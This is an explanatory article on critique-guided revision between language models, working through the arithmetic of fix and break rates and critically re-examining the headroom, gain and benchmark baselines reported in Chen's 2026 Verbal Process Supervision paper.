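# When a stronger model's critique improves a weaker model's answers

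## How one model corrects another, and how the gain is counted

Critique-guided revision is a way to improve a language model's answers using a second model's feedback. The first model, the actor, answers a question. The second, the supervisor, reads the answer and writes a critique in ordinary language rather than giving a score. The actor answers again after reading the critique. The method trains neither model, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

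Developers mostly try this with a supervisor more capable than the actor. Large models cost more to run than small ones, and if a few sentences from a large model could make a small one nearly as good, developers could use the small one for most of the work. The method also interests people who study oversight, since it is a simple case of one AI system checking another. Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested one such loop, Verbal Process Supervision, on several pairs of models and found changes ranging from a gain of 63 percentage points to a loss of 63. Part of that range comes from the models and part from arithmetic.

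### The loop, step by step

Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) give a short example in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*. The problem is to find how many positive whole numbers x make x² + 4x + 4 less than 20.

1. **The actor answers.** Its draft copies the inequality correctly, rewrites it as (x + 2)² < 16, and ends with the answer 5. The left-hand side is fine, but 20 has turned into 16. The 5 is a further mistake, because only x = 1 satisfies the line the actor wrote.
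2. **The supervisor criticises.** It goes through the draft line by line, marks the opening line correct and the rewritten one wrong, and explains that the right-hand side should have stayed at 20. It adds that the final answer is wrong and that the correct count is 2.
3. **The actor revises.** It starts again from (x + 2)² < 20. The values x = 1 and x = 2 satisfy this (they give 9 and 16), x = 3 does not (it gives 25), and the new answer is 2.

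The supervisor can then read the new answer and comment again. In Chen's version, it labels every step as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and ends the exchange by outputting a set word when it finds nothing left to correct. Otherwise, the loop ends at a round limit, which Chen set at between one and four, and the latest answer stands. Because the stopping rule relies on the supervisor's assessment rather than an answer key, the loop can stop at a wrong answer or continue past a right one.

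The critique in this example also contains the answer, so the actor may have repaired its algebra or just copied the 2. Other critiques can give away the answer too. *DeepCritic* (2025) describes a reasoning model that, when used as a critic, often continued to the end of the problem and produced the correct answer, despite instructions to stop at the first wrong step.

Researchers call it self-correction when the actor revises without any critique. Much of the best data on revision comes from that setting, where the actor and supervisor are in effect the same model. Gains are counted the same way with or without a separate supervisor.

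### What has to go right

A critique corrects a wrong answer only if the supervisor detects the error and gives usable feedback, and the actor acts on it. Answers that were already right also have to stay right.

Detecting an error and giving useful feedback on it are different skills. A comment such as "this is wrong, check your work" can be accurate without helping the actor fix the error. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, call the two skills discrimination and critiquing, and Xi and colleagues score them separately. In their test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo as supervisor judged 62.9% of solutions correctly, but its feedback enabled the actor to repair only 13.3% of the wrong ones.

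*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) counts a critique as useful only if it targets a real weakness, the actor follows it, and the targeted aspect of the text improves. It requires all three because the final result alone can be misleading. A capable actor may improve while ignoring the feedback, and good feedback may fail because the actor cannot carry it out.

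An actor can even correct an error that nobody has detected. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three models to judge their own wrong solutions to maths problems and, separately, to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions but corrected 43. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 and corrected 45. Simply trying again sometimes produces a right answer, so any loop that includes a revision gets some of that benefit whatever the critique says.

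### Who writes the final answer

People often describe three rather different arrangements as a stronger model "correcting" a weaker one.

In the standard loop **the actor revises**. The supervisor contributes only words, and the final answer is the actor's.

In some pipelines, the supervisor receives the question and the weaker model's draft and writes the final answer. The draft may contribute nothing to a higher score, since the supervisor could have solved the problem from scratch, which is known as re-solving. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) separated the contribution of the draft from that of re-solving and found that weak drafts added little beyond what a stronger reviewer could do on its own. Such a pipeline has to outscore the supervisor working alone before its gain can be credited to more than the stronger model answering the question.

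Finally, **the supervisor may only accept or reject answers**. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a loop in which a verdict of "incorrect" makes the actor try again, for at most eight rounds, after which the last solution stands. The supervisor doesn't have to explain what is wrong, but even with perfect verdicts, the loop only helps on problems that the actor can sometimes solve by itself. If the actor solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, eight independent attempts with perfect verdicts would give it a 94% chance of solving it.

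*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that accepting or rejecting an answer doesn't change it. A verdict alone therefore can't count as a correction, and should be measured by false alarms and misses instead.

The arrangements can be combined. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a supervisor for coding agents, which are models that work through a programming task over many steps. A separate check accepts or rejects each critique before the agent sees it.

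### Which model is the stronger one

The supervisor can also be stronger or weaker than the actor. A strong supervisor can often solve a problem that a weak actor cannot, so its critique can contain information that the actor lacks. A weak-actor rescue is a large gain for an actor that scores low alone and has a supervisor that scores much higher.

A weak supervisor usually has no solution to pass on to a strong model, so the hope is that its signal will bring out an ability the strong model already has. The signal can be a critique or a set of training labels. *DeepCritic* reports that a critic with 7 billion parameters helped a model with 72 billion correct its answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker models and tested whether the strong models outperformed the weaker ones. That procedure involves no critique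 or revision, so its results provide little direct evidence about the loop described above, though the two literatures often cite each other.

Three quantities describe these set-ups.

**Headroom** is the supervisor's accuracy minus the actor's accuracy when each works alone on the same task. If the supervisor scores 85% and the actor 30%, the headroom is 55 points. It is negative when the supervisor is the weaker model. Headroom varies by task, since a model can be well ahead of another in mathematics but behind it in programming.

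**Gain** is the actor's accuracy after supervision minus its accuracy alone. An actor that goes from 30% to 62% has gained 32 points.

**Performance gap recovered**, or PGR, comes from Burns and colleagues:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

The weak score is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the strong ceiling is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. If the weak score is 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has closed half of the gap and the PGR is 0.5.

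The same fraction means something different in a critique loop, where it becomes gain divided by headroom (32/55, or 0.58, in the example above). For Burns and colleagues, the upper reference point is the best that the student itself can do with good training. In the loop, it is another model's score, which an actor with a good critique could exceed. When the headroom is zero, the fraction is undefined.

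### Fix rate, break rate and the break-even point

Let A be the actor's accuracy before supervision, as a fraction. The fix rate f is the share of wrong answers that supervision makes right. The break rate r is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

Before supervision a fraction A of the answers is right and 1 − A is wrong. Of the right ones, A(1 − r) stay right. Of the wrong ones, (1 − A)f become right. The new accuracy is the sum of these two, and subtracting A leaves

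gain = (1 − A)f − A·r

The formula is arithmetic and assumes nothing about how models behave, so it holds exactly for any set of questions scored before and after revision. Reitich states it in terms of correction and corruption, while *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses recovery and harm.

Suppose a supervisor fixes half of all wrong answers and makes a tenth of the right ones wrong, so f = 0.5 and r = 0.1. For every 100 questions, actors of different strength would fare as follows.

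| Right before | Fixed | Broken | Gain | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 3 | +32 | 62 |
| 60 | 20 | 6 | +14 | 74 |
| 83.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0 | 83.3 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | −4 | 86 |

The gain is zero when (1 − A)f = A·r, which rearranges to

A = f / (f + r)

With these rates, the break-even accuracy is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. Actors below it gain and actors above it lose, even though the same rates apply to all of them. The actor at 90% loses because it has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to break, not because it handles criticism any worse than the actor at 30%.

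Several experiments report an actor-ceiling effect, in which actors that already score high improve little or get worse after critique. The table shows the same pattern arising from arithmetic alone. A high-scoring actor's decline is therefore not evidence that strong actors resist feedback, or that the supervisor was too weak for them, unless someone has also measured f and r.

In Reitich's formula, a net gain requires the fix rate to exceed the break rate multiplied by A/(1 − A), where A is the actor's accuracy. This multiplier rises quickly, from 3 for an actor at 75% to 19 for an actor at 95%. At 95%, a supervisor that breaks more than one right answer in 19 does net harm even if it fixes every error.

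Two cases in Zhang's data on self-correction show how much the gain depends on starting accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B began with 230 of 1,319 answers right, fixed 381 of the wrong ones and broke 44 of the right ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B began with 2,921 of 3,270 right, fixed 122 and broke 159. Both models fixed 35% of their errors. The smaller model broke 19.1% of its right answers and the larger one 5.4%, yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost 1.1. The larger model's rates would have produced a gain of about 28 points at the smaller model's starting accuracy.

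Comparing gain with headroom can mislead in a similar way. The formula is equivalent to gain = f − (f + r)A, so gain falls steadily as A rises. Headroom also falls, because A is subtracted to calculate it. Across model pairs, the two will therefore tend to move together even if the supervisor's ability makes no difference to f or r. A strong correlation between headroom and gain does not by itself show that the supervisor's ability affects either one.

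#### What sits behind the two rates

*The Calibration Floor* (2026), another study of self-correction, splits each rate into two factors. The fix rate is the chance of flagging a wrong answer times the chance that revision then repairs it. The break rate is the chance of flagging a right answer times the chance that revision then spoils it. The split is exact when the actor revises only flagged answers. The rates in the table could come from a supervisor that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, with an actor that repairs 62.5% of the flagged wrong answers and spoils 50% of the flagged right ones.

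A strong actor's main problem is false alarms. When the actor answers 30% of questions correctly, that supervisor raises 56 justified objections and 6 mistaken ones per 100 questions. When the actor answers 90% correctly, the supervisor raises 8 justified objections and 18 mistaken ones. The actor should then ignore most objections, but it has no way to identify which ones are mistaken.

The supervisor's ability matters only through its effect on f and r. Reitich gives a clear example, though with worked solutions instead of critiques. Two models each solved 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with the other's solutions in view. Llama 3.2 scored 83.8% alone and Mistral 34.6%. With Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 80% of its errors, broke 6% of its right answers and rose to 85.2%. With Mistral's solutions, Llama fixed 40%, broke 27% and fell to 67.4%. Those rates imply break-even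 points of 93% for Mistral and 59% for Llama. Llama's high starting accuracy contributed to its loss, but most of the difference between the two results comes from the rates.

The rates may also shift with the actor's own strength, but the evidence conflicts. Li found that DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of three models at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5, at 66%, corrected 26.8%. Li attributes this to strong models making fewer but deeper mistakes. If so, f falls as A rises, and the ceiling is lower than the table suggests. But DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Mei and colleagues studied coding agents with an outside supervisor. With supervision, stronger agents solved more of the tasks they had never solved alone, but also failed more of the tasks they had always solved. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger agents act more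 readily on whatever the supervisor tells them, which would raise both f and r.

#### Several rounds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if f and r stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards f/(f + r), the break-even point, wherever it starts. With f = 0.5 and r = 0.1, an actor at 30% rises to 62%, 75% and 80% in three rounds, and an actor at 90% falls to 86%, 84.4% and 83.8%. Accuracy climbs towards 100% only if revision never turns a right answer wrong.

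Their curves fitted five rounds of self-correction well. Constant rates are less plausible with an outside supervisor, because the errors that remain after a few rounds of good criticism are presumably harder to fix.

#### Reading published rates

Papers use different denominators when they report how many answers a critique fixes or breaks. Xie and colleagues report that a trained supervisor raised an actor's accuracy on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, from 7.88% to 11.76%, fixing 4.73% of solutions and breaking 0.85%. Those figures add up only as shares of all problems (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76). The supervisor broke about 11% of the solutions that were initially right and fixed about 5% of those that were initially wrong.

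Many other papers give only the accuracy before and after, which is not enough to recover the rates. Reitich went back to a result of Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems and fell from 191 right to 183. With those totals, the model could have made 8 right answers wrong and fixed none, or made 17 wrong and fixed all 9 of its original errors.

On multiple-choice questions, some corrections are lucky guesses, which also need to be subtracted from the gain. Someone who learns that one of four options is wrong and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares its results with that baseline. Even when an oracle guided the revision, two of the models tested corrected only about 17% of their wrong answers, half the rate expected from blind guessing.

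### The tests and the scores

Four benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, come up repeatedly in this literature:

- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for high-school students. A year's set has 30 problems, each with a whole number as its answer.
- **GPQA Diamond** has 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.
- **LiveCodeBench** collects recent competitive-programming problems, so that models are less likely to have met them in training, and scores a program by running it.
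- **SWE-bench** asks a model to change the code of a real software project so that the project's tests pass. Mei and colleagues use a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

Scores are usually given as pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single final answer. Critique loops are usually compared with majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the actor answers the same question several times and the most common answer becomes the final one. Both methods use extra computation, but majority voting needs no supervisor. Unless a critique loop scores higher than majority voting with the same amount of computation, the results are not evidence that the critique was worth having.

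The size of the test limits how much anyone can learn about f and r. On AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 points, and an actor that scores 90% has three wrong answers, so its fix rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

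## Headroom and gain compared across model pairs

In an April 2026 paper, Chen reports a correlation of +0.90 between headroom and gain from critique across eleven combinations of models and tests. Supervision raised a weak actor's score on AIME from 11.7% to 70.0%, while an actor that scored 90.2% alone fell to 80.0% with supervision.

The correlation in Chen's own table is 0.64, not 0.90. More seriously, many of the table's solo scores match figures that model developers published for other exam years or settings, and two match figures for other models. Any error in a solo score also affects the gain calculated from it.

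### The method and the pairs

Verbal Process Supervision borrows its name from process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. Chen replaces the scores with written comments on the actor's full working. The supervisor labels each step, tells the actor to leave correct steps alone, describes what is wrong with partly correct ones and gives a specific correction for incorrect ones. The actor then writes a new solution.

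In an AIME example from Chen, the actor had the right strategy but counted a boundary case twice in its last step. The supervisor approved steps 1 to 4, pointed to the double counting in step 5, and told the actor to subtract 1. The actor kept the first four steps and reached the right answer. When the supervisor instead said only that the answer was wrong and that the actor should try another way of counting, the actor dropped its strategy and made a new mistake. Chen concludes that labelling steps helps because the actor has to look for a repair in only one place. However, telling the actor to subtract 1 also nearly gave it the answer in this example.

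The pairs fall into two groups. In three of them, one OpenAI model supervised itself: GPT-5.4, or one of its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, wrote the critique at high reasoning effort and the answers at low effort. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model works through a problem before it answers. The other pairs used open-weight models, which anyone can download:

- GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, supervised NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super.
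- Google's Gemma 4, in its 31-billion-parameter version, supervised OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.
- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supervised the same gpt-oss-20b.

Each open-weight pair was tested on all three benchmarks: AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and version 6 of LiveCodeBench. The OpenAI pairs were tested on one each. Chen gives no solo score for the Mini pair on code, which leaves eleven results where the gain can be calculated.

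### The eleven results

Chen sorts the results into four regimes. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Regime | Test | Supervisor / actor | Actor alone | Supervisor alone | Headroom | Best supervised score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | AIME | GPT-5.4 Nano, high / low | 26.7 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 90.0 | +63.3 |
| Rescue | AIME | Gemma 4 / gpt-oss-20b | 11.7 | 89.2 | +77.5 | 70.0 | +58.3 |
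| Rescue | AIME | gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 11.7 | 78.3 | +66.6 | 63.3 | +51.6 |
| Marginal gain | GPQA | GPT-5.4, high / low | 92.8 | 92.8 | 0.0 | 94.9 | +2.1 |
| Marginal gain | GPQA | Gemma 4 / gpt-oss-20b | 71.5 | 84.3 | +12.8 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Marginal gain | GPQA | gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 71.5 | 80.1 | +8.6 | 72.2 | +0.7 |
| Degradation | GPQA | GLM-5.1 / Nemotron | 79.2 | 86.2 | +7.0 | 61.1 | −18.1 |
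| Degradation | AIME | GLM-5.1 / Nemotron | 90.2 | 92.7 | +2.5 | 80.0 | −10.2 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench | GLM-5.1 / Nemotron | 78.9 | 77.8 | −1.1 | 15.4 | −63.5 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench | Gemma 4 / gpt-oss-20b | 70.0 | 80.0 | +10.0 | 36.3 | −33.7 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench | gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 70.0 | 60.0 | −10.0 | 41.2 | −28.8 |

Chen concludes from these figures that headroom above 50 points brings a gain above 50, headroom between 0 and 13 points brings a gain of 0 to 5, and negative headroom brings a loss in all three cases. Only the first of these rules fits the table, and it rests on one actor taking one test under two supervisors. Of the seven results with headroom between 0 and 13 points, three are gains of about 1 or 2 points, three are losses of between 10 and 34 points, and one is the largest gain in the paper. Negative headroom occurs twice rather than three times, both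 times on code.

The best supervised score is the highest of four scores, one for each round limit. Chen chose it using the correct answers, which a developer running the loop on new questions would not have. Accuracy fell at least once between rounds in nine of the eleven cases. Chen attributes the drops to supervisors that object to correct steps, actors that make new mistakes with each rewrite, and critiques that become uninformative once a solution is nearly right.

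The choice of round matters for the small gains but hardly affects the large gains and losses. With Gemma 4 as supervisor, gpt-oss-20b peaked at 73.2% on GPQA in the third round and dropped to 67.7% in the fourth, so a fixed limit of four rounds would turn a gain of 1.7 points into a loss of 3.8. After a single round, all four GPQA pairs scored below the actor's listed solo score. Chen's text counts five gains and six losses, but the table has six gains and five losses. Scoring every pair after its fourth round would give the text's count.

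### Recomputing the correlation

Chen's +0.90 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The headroom and gain columns above give these values:

| Results included | Number of results | Correlation of headroom and gain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 0.64 |
| Without the Nano pair | 10 | 0.86 |
| Without code | 8 | 0.62 |
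| Without the Nano pair and code | 7 | 0.97 |
| Without gpt-oss-20b on AIME | 9 | 0.09 |
| Without the Nano pair, code and gpt-oss-20b on AIME | 5 | 0.12 |

The Nano pair lowers the overall correlation because it has zero headroom but a gain of 63.3 points. Its headroom is zero only because Chen lists the same solo score, 26.7%, for Nano at low and high effort. If high-effort Nano scored 90% alone, the correlation over all eleven results would be 0.89. Chen may have calculated the published figure with a supervisor score missing from the table.

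The correlation at the other end of the range, 0.97 with code and the Nano pair left out, is just as fragile because the seven remaining points form two clusters. Five have headroom of less than 13 points and gains from −18 to +2. The other two, both from gpt-oss-20b on AIME, have headroom above 65 points and gains above 50. Any two clusters that far apart will produce a high correlation. Within the cluster of five, headroom has almost no relation to gain.

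#### The term that headroom and gain share

Because headroom and gain both subtract the actor's solo score, some correlation between them is automatic, and it is possible to work out how much. Let A be the actor's solo score, S the supervisor's solo score and P the actor's score after supervision, so that headroom is S − A and gain is P − A. If the three scores have nothing to do with one another, the expected correlation is

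r = var(A) / √[(var(A) + var(S)) × (var(A) + var(P))]

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. If all three scores vary equally, r is 0.5. In Chen's table the actors' solo scores vary the most, with a standard deviation of 30 points against 19 for the supervisors' and 24 for the supervised scores. Putting those spreads into the formula gives 0.66. The correlation in the table, 0.64, is therefore about what three unrelated columns of numbers would produce.

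Gain correlates more strongly with the actor's solo score than with headroom, at −0.81. The shared term explains this figure too, since unrelated scores with the same spreads would give −0.78, so it is not good evidence that weak actors benefit most from critique. Without the Nano pair, headroom and gain correlate at 0.86, compared with the 0.74 expected from unrelated scores. The difference could reflect a real effect, but ten results are too few to establish one.

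Comparing the supervised scores directly with the solo scores avoids the shared term. Across the eleven results, the correlation between the supervised score and the supervisor's solo score is −0.04. Without the Nano pair it rises to 0.65, so actors with better supervisors tended to score higher in the remaining results. But the highest of those scores came from GPT-5.4 supervising itself, where the actor was as strong as the supervisor.

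The supervised score also has almost no relation to the actor's solo score (−0.13). This is strange, because an actor that starts with more right answers should normally have more after revision too. One explanation is that the solo and supervised scores come from different experimental conditions.

### Where the solo scores came from

A single run through AIME's 30 problems can only produce a multiple of 3.3%. All of Chen's supervised AIME scores are such multiples, but among the solo scores only Nano's 26.7% is. The others (11.7, 78.3, 89.2, 90.2 and 92.7) must be averages over several runs or come from another source, although Chen describes the paper's main figures as single runs.

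Several of Chen's scores match developers' published results. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B* reports that the model scored 90.21% on AIME 2025 and 79.23% on GPQA, which round to Chen's figures. Chen's GPQA scores for the two gpt-oss models, 71.5% and 80.1%, are the high-effort scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Chen's GPQA score for GLM-5.1, 86.2%, appears in *Z.ai's GLM-5.1 evaluates interim results and may change its approach*, and the one for GPT-5.4, 92.8%, appears in the table of OpenAI results in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use*.

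Researchers often borrow solo scores from developers, which does little harm when ranking models roughly. It is riskier when measuring the difference between a borrowed score and a new one. Developers choose the prompt, the reasoning effort and the maximum answer length, and the effect of changing any of these will be mistaken for a gain or loss from supervision. An open-weight model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test in which gpt-oss-120b, always at high effort, scored quite differently on AIME 2025 across hosts.

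Some of the matches are with the wrong test or the wrong model:

- Chen lists Gemma 4 at 89.2% on AIME 2025. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, 89.2% is the model's score on AIME 2026.
- Chen lists GLM-5.1 at 92.7% on AIME 2025. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1* gives the model 95.3% on AIME 2026, and gives 92.7% as the score of its predecessor, GLM-5, on one of the two papers in the 2026 contest.
- Chen lists Nemotron at 78.9% on LiveCodeBench. NVIDIA reports 81.19% on an older version of that benchmark. The next column of NVIDIA's table has 78.93%, for a rival model, Qwen3.5-122B.

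Chen's code scores for the gpt-oss models are also odd, with gpt-oss-120b at 60.0%, ten points below the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. In OpenAI's high-effort results, the larger model leads on every coding test, and NVIDIA lists it at 88.00% on the older LiveCodeBench. The pair's headroom of −10 points is therefore probably an error. Without this pair, Chen's rule about negative headroom would have only one example, a pair with headroom of −1.1 points.

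### How large was the AIME rescue?

The rescue of gpt-oss-20b depends on its solo score of 11.7%. OpenAI reports much higher scores for the same model on the same exam without tools: 37.1% at low reasoning effort, 72.1% at medium and 91.7% at high. Using any of these as the baseline would change the gain calculated from Chen's supervised scores.

| Solo score on AIME 2025 | Gain with Gemma 4 (70.0%) | Gain with gpt-oss-120b (63.3%) |
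|---|---|---|
| 11.7% (Chen) | +58.3 | +51.6 |
| 37.1% (OpenAI, low effort) | +32.9 | +26.2 |
| 72.1% (OpenAI, medium effort) | −2.1 | −8.8 |
| 91.7% (OpenAI, high effort) | −21.7 | −28.4 |

A fair comparison requires the same effort level. Chen's GPQA baseline for this model is the high-effort figure, and using the high-effort figure for AIME would turn the gain into a large loss. That AIME figure differs from Chen's 11.7% by a single digit, so 11.7% could be a copying error. It could equally be a real measurement, since it equals 7 correct answers out of 60, the number of questions in two runs of the exam. Gpt-oss-120b's 78.3% also equals a whole number of correct answers out of 60 (47), and it matches none of OpenAI's figures for that model.

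The supervised runs look more like low-effort runs. After one round of critique, gpt-oss-20b had 15 or 16 of the 30 problems right, depending on the supervisor, and it would be surprising if a single critique had brought a model that can solve 27 or 28 alone down to that score. If the loop did run at low effort under conditions like OpenAI's, supervision still raised the score by 26 to 33 points, about half the gain Chen reports.

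Sampling error is a smaller worry. With 30 problems, the 95% margin around a score of 70% is about 16 points either way. Chen argues that chance could not plausibly explain a rise from 11.7% to 70%, which is correct if 11.7% is the right starting point.

Even a correctly measured rescue would need careful interpretation, because gpt-oss-20b can solve about nine in ten of this exam's problems without help if it has time to reason. The exam is no longer hard for the best models, and Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists GPT-5.2 at 99.0%. When a recent reasoning model scores very low on it, the model's reasoning has usually been cut short or gone wrong in some other way. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra thinking that each round allows.

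#### The Nano pair

Low-effort GPT-5.4 Nano gained 63.3 points with the critique loop, reaching 90.0%. Chen also tried majority voting on the same model, with five answers per problem. That scored 88.9%, so almost all of the gain was available without any critique.

Those two results are hard to reconcile with a solo score of 26.7%. When an actor gives five answers to a problem, the right one needs at least two votes to win outright. To win on 88.9% of the problems, correct answers must make up at least 36% of all answers, and in practice much more, because some problems will get four or five correct answers. A solo accuracy of 26.7% is possible only if many answers were blank or unreadable and were left out of the vote count. Otherwise, the low-effort Nano in Chen's experiment was a much better solver than its listed score suggests.

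*GPT-5.4 Benchmark Review* (Meany, 2026) gives the same 26.7%, using results from the evaluation company LayerLens. LayerLens appears to have tested the models with little or no reasoning. In its results, the full GPT-5.4 scored even lower on AIME 2025, at 16.67%, and Nano scored 3.81% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many academic subjects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* reports 24.3% for Nano on that test, without tools and at the highest effort setting.

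High-effort Nano presumably scores far above 26.7% on AIME. OpenAI reports that it scores 82.8% on GPQA at the highest setting, 11 points more than gpt-oss-20b at high effort, and gpt-oss-20b reaches 91.7% on AIME. So the pair probably had a lot of headroom and would fit Chen's pattern better than it appears to in the table. But the gain would also be smaller with a fair starting score for the actor.

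Chen argues that majority voting could not have corrected gpt-oss-20b's answers, because a vote among mostly wrong answers gives a wrong answer. That would generally hold if the model's true accuracy were 11.7%. But Chen reports no voting result for gpt-oss-20b, and voting did very well in the Nano result, with an actor whose listed score was also low.

### Majority voting and Reflexion

Chen compared Verbal Process Supervision with two other methods on the three GPT-5.4 pairs. These comparisons are the most useful part of the paper because they don't depend on the listed solo scores.

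Reflexion, introduced by other researchers in 2023, has a model reflect in words on a failed attempt before it tries again. In Chen's version, the supervisor saw only the actor's final answer and wrote two or three general sentences about it, without mentioning particular steps. Chen checked 20 outputs per benchmark to make sure the comments stayed general.

| Test and actor | Majority voting | Reflexion | Verbal Process Supervision |
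|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, GPT-5.4 | 89.9% | 86.4% | 94.9% |
| AIME, GPT-5.4 Nano | 88.9% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 Mini | 41.7% | 37.9% | 50.0% |

The step-by-step critique beat the general one by 8.5 to 12.1 points. The general critique also lost to majority voting on all three tests, so its feedback, though from a model running at higher effort, helped less than a few extra attempts by the actor. These results are the paper's best evidence that the content of a critique matters.

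Chen attributes the advantage over Reflexion to granularity, meaning how closely the feedback refers to individual steps. But the experiment also changed what the supervisor saw. The step-by-step supervisor read the actor's full working, while the Reflexion supervisor saw only the final answer, so it could not have located an error even if the prompt had allowed it to. Testing a supervisor that read the working but wrote only general comments would separate the two effects.

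The advantage over majority voting is smaller and less consistent. On GPQA it is 5 points, or about 10 of 198 questions. Chen considers this gap fairly secure, and the choice of round doesn't explain it, since the loop scored between 93.9% and 94.9% in rounds two to four. On AIME the two methods effectively tie, with a difference of 1.1 points. Chen describes this as one extra correct answer, but one answer is worth 3.3 points, and a single run cannot score 88.9%. Chen estimates that four rounds of supervision used 1.2 to 1.4 times as much computation as five votes.

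Chen also presents the 94.9% on GPQA as a new record, ahead of a previous best of 94.1%. The score is 2.1 points above GPT-5.4's listed solo score, a difference that Chen notes is within the single-run margin of ±3.6 points. The Decoder's table already listed GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version of the model, at 94.4%, a difference of one question from Chen's result.

### Do strong actors lose?

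There is less evidence for an actor ceiling than for a rescue. Only two actors in the table scored above 90% alone. With critique, Nemotron fell from 90.2% to 80.0% on AIME, a loss of three problems, and low-effort GPT-5.4 rose from 92.8% to 94.9% on GPQA.

GPT-5.4's true gain was probably larger. The 92.8% that Chen lists for both effort levels is OpenAI's published score, and low-effort GPT-5.4 may well have scored below 90% under Chen's conditions. Five-way voting among its low-effort answers reached only 89.9%, and voting on multiple-choice questions seldom does worse than a single answer from a model this accurate. If so, a strong actor gained at least five points from a supervisor that was the same model thinking for longer. Chen similarly suggests that extra reasoning effort gives the supervisor an advantage on particular steps that average scores don't capture.

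Nemotron's score fell on every test, and by far the most on code, where its listed solo score was lower than on AIME. A ceiling therefore seems a worse explanation than something about this pair or the way Chen ran it. Chen suggests that the GPQA result came from a mismatch between model families, with GLM-5.1's feedback ill-suited to Nemotron's reasoning style and tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads. But Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b also come from different families, and that pair made a small gain on GPQA and one of the largest on AIME. The tokenizer is unlikely to be the cause, since the critique passes between the models as ordinary text.

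The size of Nemotron's first drop also points to a problem with the set-up. On AIME it scored 63.3% after one round. If it started from 90.2%, the supervisor must have broken about 30% of the actor's right answers in that round, and more if it fixed any wrong ones. A supervisor that can solve more than 90% of the problems itself should not do so much damage. Nemotron then rose to 80.0% in the second round and fell to 70.0% in the third. Those swings would be less puzzling if the model had never reached 90.2% under Chen's conditions, but only a solo run under the same conditions could show whether it did.

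### Code

All three open-weight pairs scored far below their actors' listed solo scores on LiveCodeBench. Chen suggests this is because the decisive errors in competitive programming, such as a loop that stops one step early or a number too large for the computer to store, appear when a program runs. A supervisor that only reads the code may miss these, so Chen proposes adding test results to the critique.

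The proposal is sensible, but the explanation covers only part of the result. A supervisor that can't see errors will have a low fix rate, which alone would leave the score unchanged. Nemotron's fall from 78.9% to 15.4% requires a break rate of at least 80%. For gpt-oss-20b, the minimum is 48% with Gemma 4 as supervisor and 41% with gpt-oss-120b. The supervisors may have persuaded the actors to abandon many working programs, or the rewritten programs may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a format the scoring software couldn't read. A third possibility is that the actors never scored 70% or 79% under these conditions. Chen's tables can't distinguish between these explanations.

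The remaining code pair supports the third possibility. GPT-5.4 Mini has no listed solo score, but its voting result of 41.7% is a reasonable substitute. Independently written programs are rarely identical, so a vote among five usually ends in a tie, which Chen broke at random, and the result should be close to the accuracy of a single answer. With step-by-step critique, the model scored 50.0%, so critique appears to have improved the code in the one case where Chen measured both figures under the same conditions. *Verbal Process Supervision Elicits Better Coding Agents* (Chen, Huang and Yao, 2025) had also reported a benefit for programming, although with agents rather than a simple critique loop.

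### One actor under two supervisors

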